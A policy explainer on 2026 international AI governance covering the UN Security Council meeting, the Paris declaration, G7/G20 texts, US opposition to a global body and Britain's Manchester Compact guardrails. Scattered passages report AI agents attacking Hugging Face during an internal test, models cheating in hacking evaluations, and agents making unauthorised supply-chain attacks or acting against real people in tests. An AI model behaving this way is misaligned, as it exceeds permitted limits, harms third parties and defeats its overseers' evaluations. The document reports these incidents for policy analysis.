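At the Council's meeting on 23 September, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said that the international community "must now regulate" it. The previous year's expert speakers had been academics, but this time the Council also heard from the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

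Amodei wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do. He also asked for common standards on testing, loss of control and misuse, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about incidents (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

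These requests overlap heavily with the leaders' call, so two of the most important developers agreed with more than 20 governments on much of what a common system should contain. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Both executives also promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News pointed out that each company had released new models in the week or so since their first public calls to "pace the frontier". These releases show how little time an international body would have to react. They do not show that either executive was insincere, since a developer can think a particular model safe and still want rules for the next one.

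Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). His warning was much blunter than the panel's report, in which the co-chairs had deliberately avoided advising governments.

The states disagreed about what to do. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company leaders that the world could not leave safety to them. He promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20 in 2027, which would put the work outside the UN. Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, opposed any "new global governance structure". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the country "rejects" global regulation of AI.

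China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its AI technology and urged states to promote open-source models. Fu also warned against forming cliques and forcing other countries to take sides. Chinese diplomats support a role for the UN in AI, but in the published accounts of this speech Fu did not ask for mandatory testing or a body to verify it.

### What followed in November

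At a meeting France convened in Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration. The text appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025. The signatories named the September call and the Security Council meeting among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for the declaration.

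Six of the governments had also backed the call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also signed. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

In some ways, the Paris text is more specific than the call:

- Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.
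- The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them.
- Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies.

The first of these is relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which involved models that OpenAI was testing internally. The Paris text is weaker on independent evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. This falls well short of mandatory testing.

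The declaration also left out the new institution, possibly because it needed the support of companies and of governments that had not signed the September call, though Britain and Japan may have had no objection to an institution. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

Three days later, the AI ministers of Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways in which their countries' initiatives could "reinforce cooperation" in international forums, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, will also share good practice on testing. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention a new international body.

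### Who would set the thresholds?

The leaders wanted states to meet "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they didn't name any thresholds or say who should set them. Ministers in Seoul had already taken on that job, found it difficult, and missed their own deadline.

Companies set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. They know their models best, but a company that sets a low threshold may have to delay a profitable product. The Paris signatories gave governments more of the responsibility. Developers there committed to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". National standards are easier to implement than an international threshold because some countries already have these authorities, but each authority could choose a different limit.

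The UN panel has the necessary scientific expertise but would need a new mandate. Even then, science could settle only part of the question. Researchers can estimate how much a model improves a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus, but whether a doubling is acceptable is a political judgement. Governments that hope to gain from AI may judge it differently from those that mainly fear it.

Someone would also have to establish that a model had crossed a threshold. The developer normally finds out first, often months before release. If only the developer and its home government know, an international body cannot convene anyone until one of them tells it. A threshold would therefore need a reporting duty with a deadline. The leaders asked for reports of serious incidents, which would not necessarily include worrying test results. The Paris signatories came closer to covering such results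 when they recognised the value of sharing "precursor signals of serious harm".

### What would "verification" cover?

An oversight body could verify at least three different claims. It might check whether a model can do something dangerous, which is what Amodei asked governments to work out. It might check that a company ran the tests it reported and kept the safeguards it promised. Or it might check that a state is not secretly letting a company or its own army train a model outside the rules.

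The first check requires access to the model, and the second requires access to the company's records and staff. The third is closest to arms control and much the most intrusive, because inspectors would have to look for activity that nobody had declared. Bengio's argument that rivals need verifiable agreements applies mainly to this third kind. Friendly governments could probably accept the first two kinds fairly soon, through institutes that already test models together. (A later section covers the methods.)

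The UN's separation of civilian and military AI would make the third check particularly difficult. If an oversight body covered only civilian AI, as the panel and the Dialogue do, a government could exempt a model from oversight by calling it military. The leaders did not exclude military models from their call, but they also did not say that inspectors should have access to them, and few governments would readily agree to such access.

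### What the veto means for enforcement

The Security Council can order binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, can therefore each block sanctions against themselves. The Stimson Center noted after the 2025 debate that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

Suppose a new body reported that an American company had released a model that had failed the required tests, and that the US government had done nothing. The United States could veto any penalty, and China could do the same for a Chinese company. Either could also use its veto to protect a friendly state that hosted a developer's data centres.

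The Council could still act when its permanent members have a common interest. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution might require states to stop such groups from obtaining dangerous AI models. The United States and China would probably find that easier to accept than inspections of their own companies.

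The veto can also end monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the following month. An AI inspectorate that depended on the Council for its mandate would run the same risk. A treaty could avoid this by giving the inspectorate its own governing board, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the treaty would not bind countries that refused to join.

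Convening states is much easier. The Security Council treats a decision to hold a meeting as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it, and the General Assembly has no veto. Of everything the leaders wanted from a new institution, emergency meetings would be the hardest for the United States or China to block. But a meeting about a dangerous model would achieve little if the country where its developer is based did not attend.

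The countries behind the call could also begin enforcement in their own markets by banning the sale of models that had not passed agreed tests, and no UN vote could stop them. American developers earn money in Europe, Canada and Australia, so many would probably comply. But market rules work poorly on models that developers use only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test.

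## What did the G7 and G20 agree on in 2026, and why does the United States oppose a new body?

In June 2026, G7 leaders asked their officials to study the risks of frontier models, mainly in finance and cybersecurity. In September, G20 ministers agreed on principles for helping new technologies reach the market. Neither group agreed on a minimum safety standard or an oversight body. The United States chaired the G20 that year and opposed any new institution, although at home it was testing frontier models before release and had forced a company to withdraw two of them.

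### The dispute before Évian

The G7 met in Évian from 15 to 17 June, just after a clash between the US government and Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5, a closely related model with strong hacking capabilities. The government cited national security and a suspected flaw that adversaries might exploit, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think the flaw justified the order.

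*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied by shutting down both models worldwide without notice. Users in the other six G7 countries lost access because of a decision their governments had no say in.

### What the G7 leaders agreed

The leaders' economic statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has one paragraph on AI. In it, the leaders gave officials three tasks:

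- Finance ministers and central bank governors should discuss AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors and technology companies.
- The G7's cyber expert group should share more information and identify good practice, "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk to one another more within existing G7 groups.

The G7 leaders set no deadlines in 2026 and asked nothing of developers. Their 2023 Hiroshima code had covered far more, including external testing before release and protection of model weights.

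Bitter reports that the leaders also agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which would make national test results easier to compare.

Leaders went further in their discussions at the summit than in the text. Over a working lunch, they and AI executives agreed that Western countries should jointly restrict the most capable models to keep China at bay, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). President Macron of France urged democracies to cooperate on regulation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an "international forum", according to WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

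### The "trusted partners" scheme

The other G7 members also wanted their access back. Macron argued that Europe needed Mythos to protect its energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that sharing the best models safely was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States.

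The proposed compromise was a "trusted partners" scheme that would provide a way around the American restrictions. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Leaders discussed the idea mainly with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

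The leaders' statement does not mention the scheme, and the press accounts give no conditions for joining. It matters, for example, whether a partner would get a model with its usual safeguards or one that will freely look for ways to break into software. Defenders may need the second kind, but it would be more dangerous if it leaked.

Washington lifted its controls on 30 June. Anthropic and the government then continued Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos to secure their software. Anthropic had said the programme would add 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But the US Commerce Department can still withdraw access, so a hospital network that comes to rely on Mythos could suddenly lose it.

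Even a generous version of the scheme would only set rules for who may use a model, whereas a shared safety standard would govern how developers test and protect it. Partners could run their own tests on the models they received but would have no right to see one before its release.

### What G20 ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and promised to return the group to its "core mission" of economic growth, according to NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026*. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public safety, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026).

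The ministers issued a statement with six parts, on innovation policy, public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. They also agreed on a separate text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which lists 24 aims for governments at three stages of a technology's life:

1. In research, governments should fund basic science in ways that attract private investors, build shared infrastructure and cut paperwork for researchers.
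2. In commercialisation, they should support real-world trials, buy new products themselves and offer "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials that are exempt from some rules.
3. In adoption, they should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and write new ones only for gaps.

For example, a government might fund research on AI that reads X-rays and let a few hospitals try the product in a sandbox. The existing medical device regulator would then decide whether to approve it. New rules would cover only gaps in the existing rules, such as software that changes after approval.

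This approach suits products with one main use. A frontier model can write legal advice, computer code and instructions for growing a virus, so it falls under many regulators or none. No sector's regulator is obviously responsible for a developer's internal tests either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from such a test.

The ministers left room for new rules on such problems, because they wanted governments to focus new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave drone deliveries as an example because aviation rules were not designed for them. A government could plausibly argue that AI agents escaping their developer's control are at least as novel as drone deliveries.

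Kratsios wanted to keep this exception narrow. GDN Online reported that he warned, in remarks prepared for the meeting, against treating every new technology as a "first-of-a-kind policy problem".

### What the G20 texts contain on safety

The Carolina Principles cover "emerging technologies" in general and do not mention artificial intelligence. Their references to risk are brief. Under the principles, for instance, governments should keep "appropriate risk management" in sandboxes and weigh what would be lost by delaying a technology when they consider regulating it.

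In the main statement, from the G20 (2026), ministers wanted AI to be "secure and trustworthy" and said that good policy should protect people from risks. They also encouraged better "measurement science" for AI and acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019. They used the word "safety" only once, in a passage about comparing test data between trading partners.

The ministers did not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. They also left out the main elements of the autumn's safety proposals: pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting, protection of model weights and an oversight body. The real-world trials they supported mostly test whether a product works.

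They did affirm that competition would let consumers choose the AI models that best met their needs. Consumers can judge whether a model writes good emails, but not whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and they have little reason to pay more for a model that would not. Competition alone is therefore unlikely to produce enough testing for this risk.

The ministers also called on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies. Members could still take part in international talks, so forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue can continue. The appeal to sovereignty does not rule out a joint institution, since states exercise their sovereignty when they sign a treaty, but a government that dislikes inspections could cite it to oppose them.

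The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Neither the principles nor the ministers' statement contains such a call, although a US official had said Washington would ask for one.

### Who accepted the texts

Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" agreed to the innovation statement. China accepted it, although in the same week it objected to parts of a G20 finance ministers' text on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Since China was willing to object to wording it disliked, it presumably found the innovation text harmless or useful. The British government published the G20 (2026) statement on its website two days later.

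Lutnick's number leaves some doubt about South Africa's position. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. According to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, President Trump had announced that South Africa would not be welcome at the Miami summit and had invited Poland, which is not a member. The ministers described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and did not list the countries present, so their text does not show whether South Africa agreed.

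Within three weeks of accepting the G20 statement, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Turkey also signed the leaders' call for stronger oversight. They could do both because the G20 text is voluntary and vague. For the same reason, their acceptance of it does not imply support for the American view that no new body is necessary.

### The American case

Kratsios set out the administration's position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to the White House's text (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs and interests of particular people, "and so it must be local".

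The argument from sovereignty is serious. A country with few doctors may sensibly accept a medical chatbot that a richer country would reject. Citizens can also vote out a government whose AI rules they dislike, but not an international agency.

Leaving AI rules to each country works better for everyday uses of AI than for the largest risks. A country's own rules alone cannot protect it if someone abroad uses a stolen or badly tested model to attack its power grid. A minimum international standard would cover only the most dangerous capabilities, so each country could still decide about chatbots in its clinics.

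American officials also argue that regulation slows innovation. "Governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did," Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said in June, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A stronger version of this argument, which officials don't usually make, is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and countries that try different ones can learn from each other's failures. A mistake in a global standard would affect everyone at once, and many governments would have to agree to correct it.

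But companies that sell worldwide already face different rules in different markets, and a test that every country accepted could save them money. Kratsios named a lack of regulatory certainty as one of the main limits on AI use in the United States. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, argues that shared standards and public institutions can promote innovation.

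Some AI companies also support shared standards, and AI executives offered the G7 a common framework for setting them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable. The companies' support is not decisive, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a smaller competitor.

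In New Delhi, Kratsios raised a separate concern when he warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralized control". An agency that decided who could train the strongest models would have enormous power, and a government that gained influence over it could use that power to hold back rivals.

This argument is strong against an international licensing agency but weak against a body that shares incident reports. The G20's Financial Stability Board, for example, monitors risks without running any country's banks. According to Stan, its chair told G20 finance ministers in the week of the Chapel Hill meeting that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

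The last main argument is about China. The administration's AI Action Plan explicitly aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and CSIS agrees that China sees UN governance as a chance to weaken America's lead. In a body where every state had one vote, countries without frontier developers could pass rules that mostly burdened American companies. American companies would also find it harder to cheat than Chinese ones, because they face independent courts, a free press and employees who talk to reporters, while a secret Chinese project might go unnoticed for years.

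Staying away does not remove Chinese influence, however. According to CSIS, the administration chose to reduce the role of international bodies instead of leading them, which leaves China more room. China has also launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Landau dismissed along with UN governance. The danger of cheating is a good reason to refuse an agreement that nobody can verify, but also to invest in better verification.

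A disagreement about how dangerous AI is underlies all these arguments. At the Security Council in 2025, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". President Trump was more cautious in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

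### What Washington offers instead

The administration prefers coalitions that it can lead. In June 2026 it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, under which governments should approach AI mainly as a source of growth. Landau said more than 20 countries supported the initiative. About as many backed the rival call for an international institution in September, so *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) somewhat exaggerates the administration's isolation.

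Washington also wants allies to buy American AI. Its AI Exports Program would sell packages that include everything from chips and data centres to models and software applications. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July, but the programme was still at an early stage a year after its announcement, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

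The administration has supported one international use of verification. In 2025, Trump offered to develop an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and said that the UN could play a "constructive" role, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The system would check on weapons rather than AI companies, but the offer suggests that the administration can accept verification when it recognises the danger.

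### What Washington does at home

The administration has built up its own oversight while opposing oversight abroad. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre extended its pre-release tests to more developers, having already renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

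An executive order followed in early June. It lets developers voluntarily show the government their most capable models before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. The preview can last up to 30 days, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026).

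The government went beyond the voluntary system about ten days later, when it used export controls against Anthropic. These laws restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the White House's request and told the government who they were, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI may have found the request hard to refuse after seeing Anthropic lose two models.

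The administration can reconcile these policies by saying that it has only ever opposed foreign control of AI. On this view, an elected American government decides about American models, other governments may decide about theirs, and the June order is an exercise of sovereignty.

The administration's other arguments are less consistent with its conduct. If restrictions hold back innovation, Washington's own restrictions should too. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the order damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI, since foreign customers have less reason to rely on models that can be shut off. Under the Carolina Principles, regulation should be "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable", but a classified threshold and a worldwide shutdown without notice are neither transparent nor predictable.

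The order also affected other countries' sovereignty. The US government decided which frontier models people in France or Japan could use, and their governments could only ask it to reconsider. As long as most frontier developers are American, rejecting international governance leaves one government with many of the decisions that matter to everyone.

The US testing centre could in theory do some of an international body's work by sharing its results, but its independence has become less clear. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. Its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Allies might reasonably wonder whether they would receive the centre's warnings about American models unedited.

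### The agenda for Miami

G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the president's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic. As of early December, the outcome is unknown.

The G20's 2026 agenda is not a natural setting for new safety rules. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026) lists the three official themes as growth, affordable energy and innovation, the last of which includes "supporting super intelligence". The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026) reports that the growth theme comes with a promise to remove regulatory burdens.

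AI was not prominent in early negotiations over the leaders' declaration. According to two delegation members cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), American negotiators at a meeting in Washington in late June wanted to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, investment and "fair trade". The two members complained that the United States was treating the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The Hugging Face attack and the September call came later and may have changed some governments' priorities.

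In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, so the United States can keep any mention of an oversight body out of the declaration, and other members can block a sentence that rules one out. Blocking such a sentence would matter to Britain, which plans to seek common safety standards when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

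## What would Britain's proposed Manchester Compact require?

The Manchester Compact would commit the G20 to four principles for advanced AI, which the British government calls guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. Bad actors should not have access to AI.

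Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that G20 leaders will agree on the Compact during Britain's 2027 presidency. EconoTimes stressed that it is "not an agreed pact". Burnham's office described each guardrail in a single sentence, so most of the details are still open.

### From the UN speech to the announcement

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In September, just before his first speech to the UN General Assembly, he told reporters that warnings from people who know the technology had made him think again about AI. He argued that Britain's relationships with the European Union, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

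In his speech on 22 September, he committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. He also wanted governments rather than technology companies to make the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. A day later, the government chose Manchester as the place for a deal, on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

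Burnham presented the four guardrails on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also created a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The weekend before, he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research.

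A cyberattack that had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline gave Burnham an example of the danger. He said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was still under way.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

The main evidence behind the announcement came from the AI Security Institute. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had briefed Burnham a day earlier in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which he asked them to publish.

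The directors made two main claims, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The first is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The second is that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

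Together, these led the directors to conclude that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a line Burnham read to MPs. The directors added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote only that nobody has good evidence that safety techniques will work on stronger models, not that the techniques will fail.

The institute's earlier tests support the second claim better than the first. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on.) These results show that strong models still do things their operators have not allowed,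 but they do not measure how close AI is to designing its own successors. The companies hold most of the evidence on that question, which is one reason Burnham wants them to disclose more.

### Telling when AI goes wrong and stepping in

Under the first guardrail, AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to see when it is going wrong and intervene. A developer would need at least a way to monitor its AI systems, staff with the authority to stop them, and a working shutdown mechanism. Several developers already promised shutdown mechanisms in the Paris declaration of November 2026.

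Monitoring is harder. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published two days after the announcement, describes "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, for example by examining its actions and outputs. It warns that many of the methods are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

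The government has not said how reliable the monitoring would have to be. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, one in a thousand of them is unauthorised, and the monitor catches 99% of those. Ten unauthorised actions would still get through every day. That might be tolerable if the agents book meetings, but not if they run a power grid.

It is also unclear who "we" refers to, because a customer, a developer and a government may want different things from the same system. The government has not said whether the guardrail covers models that a company uses only internally, though Burnham's concern about AI building AI suggests that it should.

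The hardest case is a model that its developer can no longer monitor well. The guardrail could be read strictly, as forbidding building or using such a model, or loosely, as only requiring developers to do their best. The government has not chosen between these readings. The strict one would make the guardrail one of the strongest rules any government has proposed.

### Disclosing risks and reporting incidents

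The second guardrail would require developers to be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents", so that governments and the public learn about the risks. To carry it out, a government would need an office to receive the reports and staff who could understand them. A company would need to decide which events to report and have someone available to report them at short notice.

The proposal does not define "quick" with a specific time limit. In a related field, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. That duty is aimed at organisations that suffer attacks, so it would not obviously cover a developer whose AI agents carried one out.

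Even a 24-hour deadline could be disputed if it were unclear when the 24 hours began. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack two days after the alert that made it stop its tests, but only one day after it linked those tests to the attack. Its report would probably have been late if the deadline ran from the alert, but might have been on time if it ran from when OpenAI understood what had happened.

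The Compact would also need separate rules for confidential and public reports. A developer that finds a new way to break into hospital computers should tell the hospitals' defenders at once, but publishing the details would help attackers. Burnham's office has not mentioned any such rules.

The guardrail also refers only to developers, although testers can cause incidents as well. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work. Britain wants companies to be this open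 about incidents, but a rule that covered only developers would not have required the institute to disclose this one.

### Letting independent experts check

The third guardrail reads "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". Checking how a company manages risk goes further than testing a model. An expert might also have to read internal safety reports, interview staff and find out whether managers acted on a warning.

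"Can check" is weaker than "must check", because a company could comply by letting experts in when they ask, even if nobody ever asks. The government has not explained who counts as independent, and a company could reasonably propose a contractor it pays. The government also has not said whether the checks would come before a model's release, or what would happen if the experts thought a company was managing its risks badly.

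Britain has more capacity for this work than most countries. The institute employs over a hundred technical experts, and Burnham has offered their help to other countries and to developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. But the paper also notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. This gives it a reason to avoid offending them, even if its staff are honest.

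Checks on Chinese developers would be harder still. The institute and its American counterpart have jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They would need Beijing's permission to access the developer's staff and records to learn how the company manages risk.

### Keeping AI from bad actors

Under the fourth guardrail, the public should be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm", that developers build it for science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. Business Quarter summarised the guardrail as directing technology towards beneficial uses and EconoTimes as protection against misuse, which are separate aims. A government could pursue the first by funding medical research, but that would not stop a criminal from using a model.

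To keep AI from bad actors, companies would at a minimum have to protect their model weights, check who uses their most dangerous tools and train models to refuse harmful requests. Governments would have to investigate misuse and perhaps restrict who may buy access. The British government has not defined "bad actor". Most countries would include terrorists and criminal gangs, but they would disagree about whether to include one another's armies and intelligence services.

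Britain has also not said what the guardrail means for open-weight models, which are a serious problem for any such rule because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the latest gap holds, keeping a closed model away from criminals delays their access to similar abilities by about half a year, which gives useful time to fix vulnerable software but not lasting protection.

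Removing dangerous material from a model's training data could help. The institute tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and found it effective, but the effect might not last if someone trains the model further. A strict rule might therefore bar developers from releasing the weights of some models. China would probably object, since its UN ambassador urged states in September to promote open-source AI.

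### The standards promised before Miami

The details may come from the institute. Burnham's office promised that the institute would publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, but it did not appear to have done so by early December.

The closest substitute is the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October to follow up Burnham's UN speech. The institute argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. Standards based on this view would have to cover training and internal use, as well as testing just before release.

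The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and that it wanted to help establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. Under this plan, engineers would first agree on what works, standards organisations would write it down, and governments could then choose whether to require it.

Starting with best practice avoids the risk that a premature standard will force everyone to use a method that does not work. The primer on monitorability shows how much engineers still have to learn. But developing best practice first takes time. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow roughly three- to eightfold in size between Burnham's announcement and the Manchester summit. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

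Publishing the standards only days before Miami would also leave governments little time to study them. Britain may mainly want to start a discussion there that it can lead once it holds the presidency.

### A coalition of the willing, or a deal with Washington and Beijing?

Burnham says he wants an agreement among G20 members, which the United States and China would both have to accept. The alternative is a "coalition of the willing", in which countries that want stricter rules adopt them without waiting for the others.

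Under Burnham's plan, Britain will first seek consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a summary of a Politico analysis by the Greek news site Enikos. Britain will have to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions while dealing with warnings from technology companies and divisions inside its own government.

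Politico compared Burnham with Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who used the group to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. That precedent is encouraging because it produced a lasting institution, the Financial Stability Board. But Brown negotiated after banks had failed, whereas Burnham is asking governments to act before a comparable disaster, when the drawbacks of the rules are easier to see than the benefits.

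The case for including the United States and China is that a coalition without them could do little about models that their companies train and use internally. Burnham's biggest worry, AI that improves itself, would arise in those models.

The case against waiting for both is that they may agree only to something very weak, as they did in New Delhi. President Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX". Before meeting Trump in September, Burnham said he would reassure him that Britain planned a measured approach.

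A coalition could begin with countries that already work together. The international network of AI institutes includes the United States, and Britain made separate agreements with Australia, Germany and Norway in 2026. Such a group could probably agree on independent checks much faster than the whole G20. But China is not in the network and might see a coalition built on it as a Western bloc. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House in September, urged governments to take Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously, but not to use them as an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

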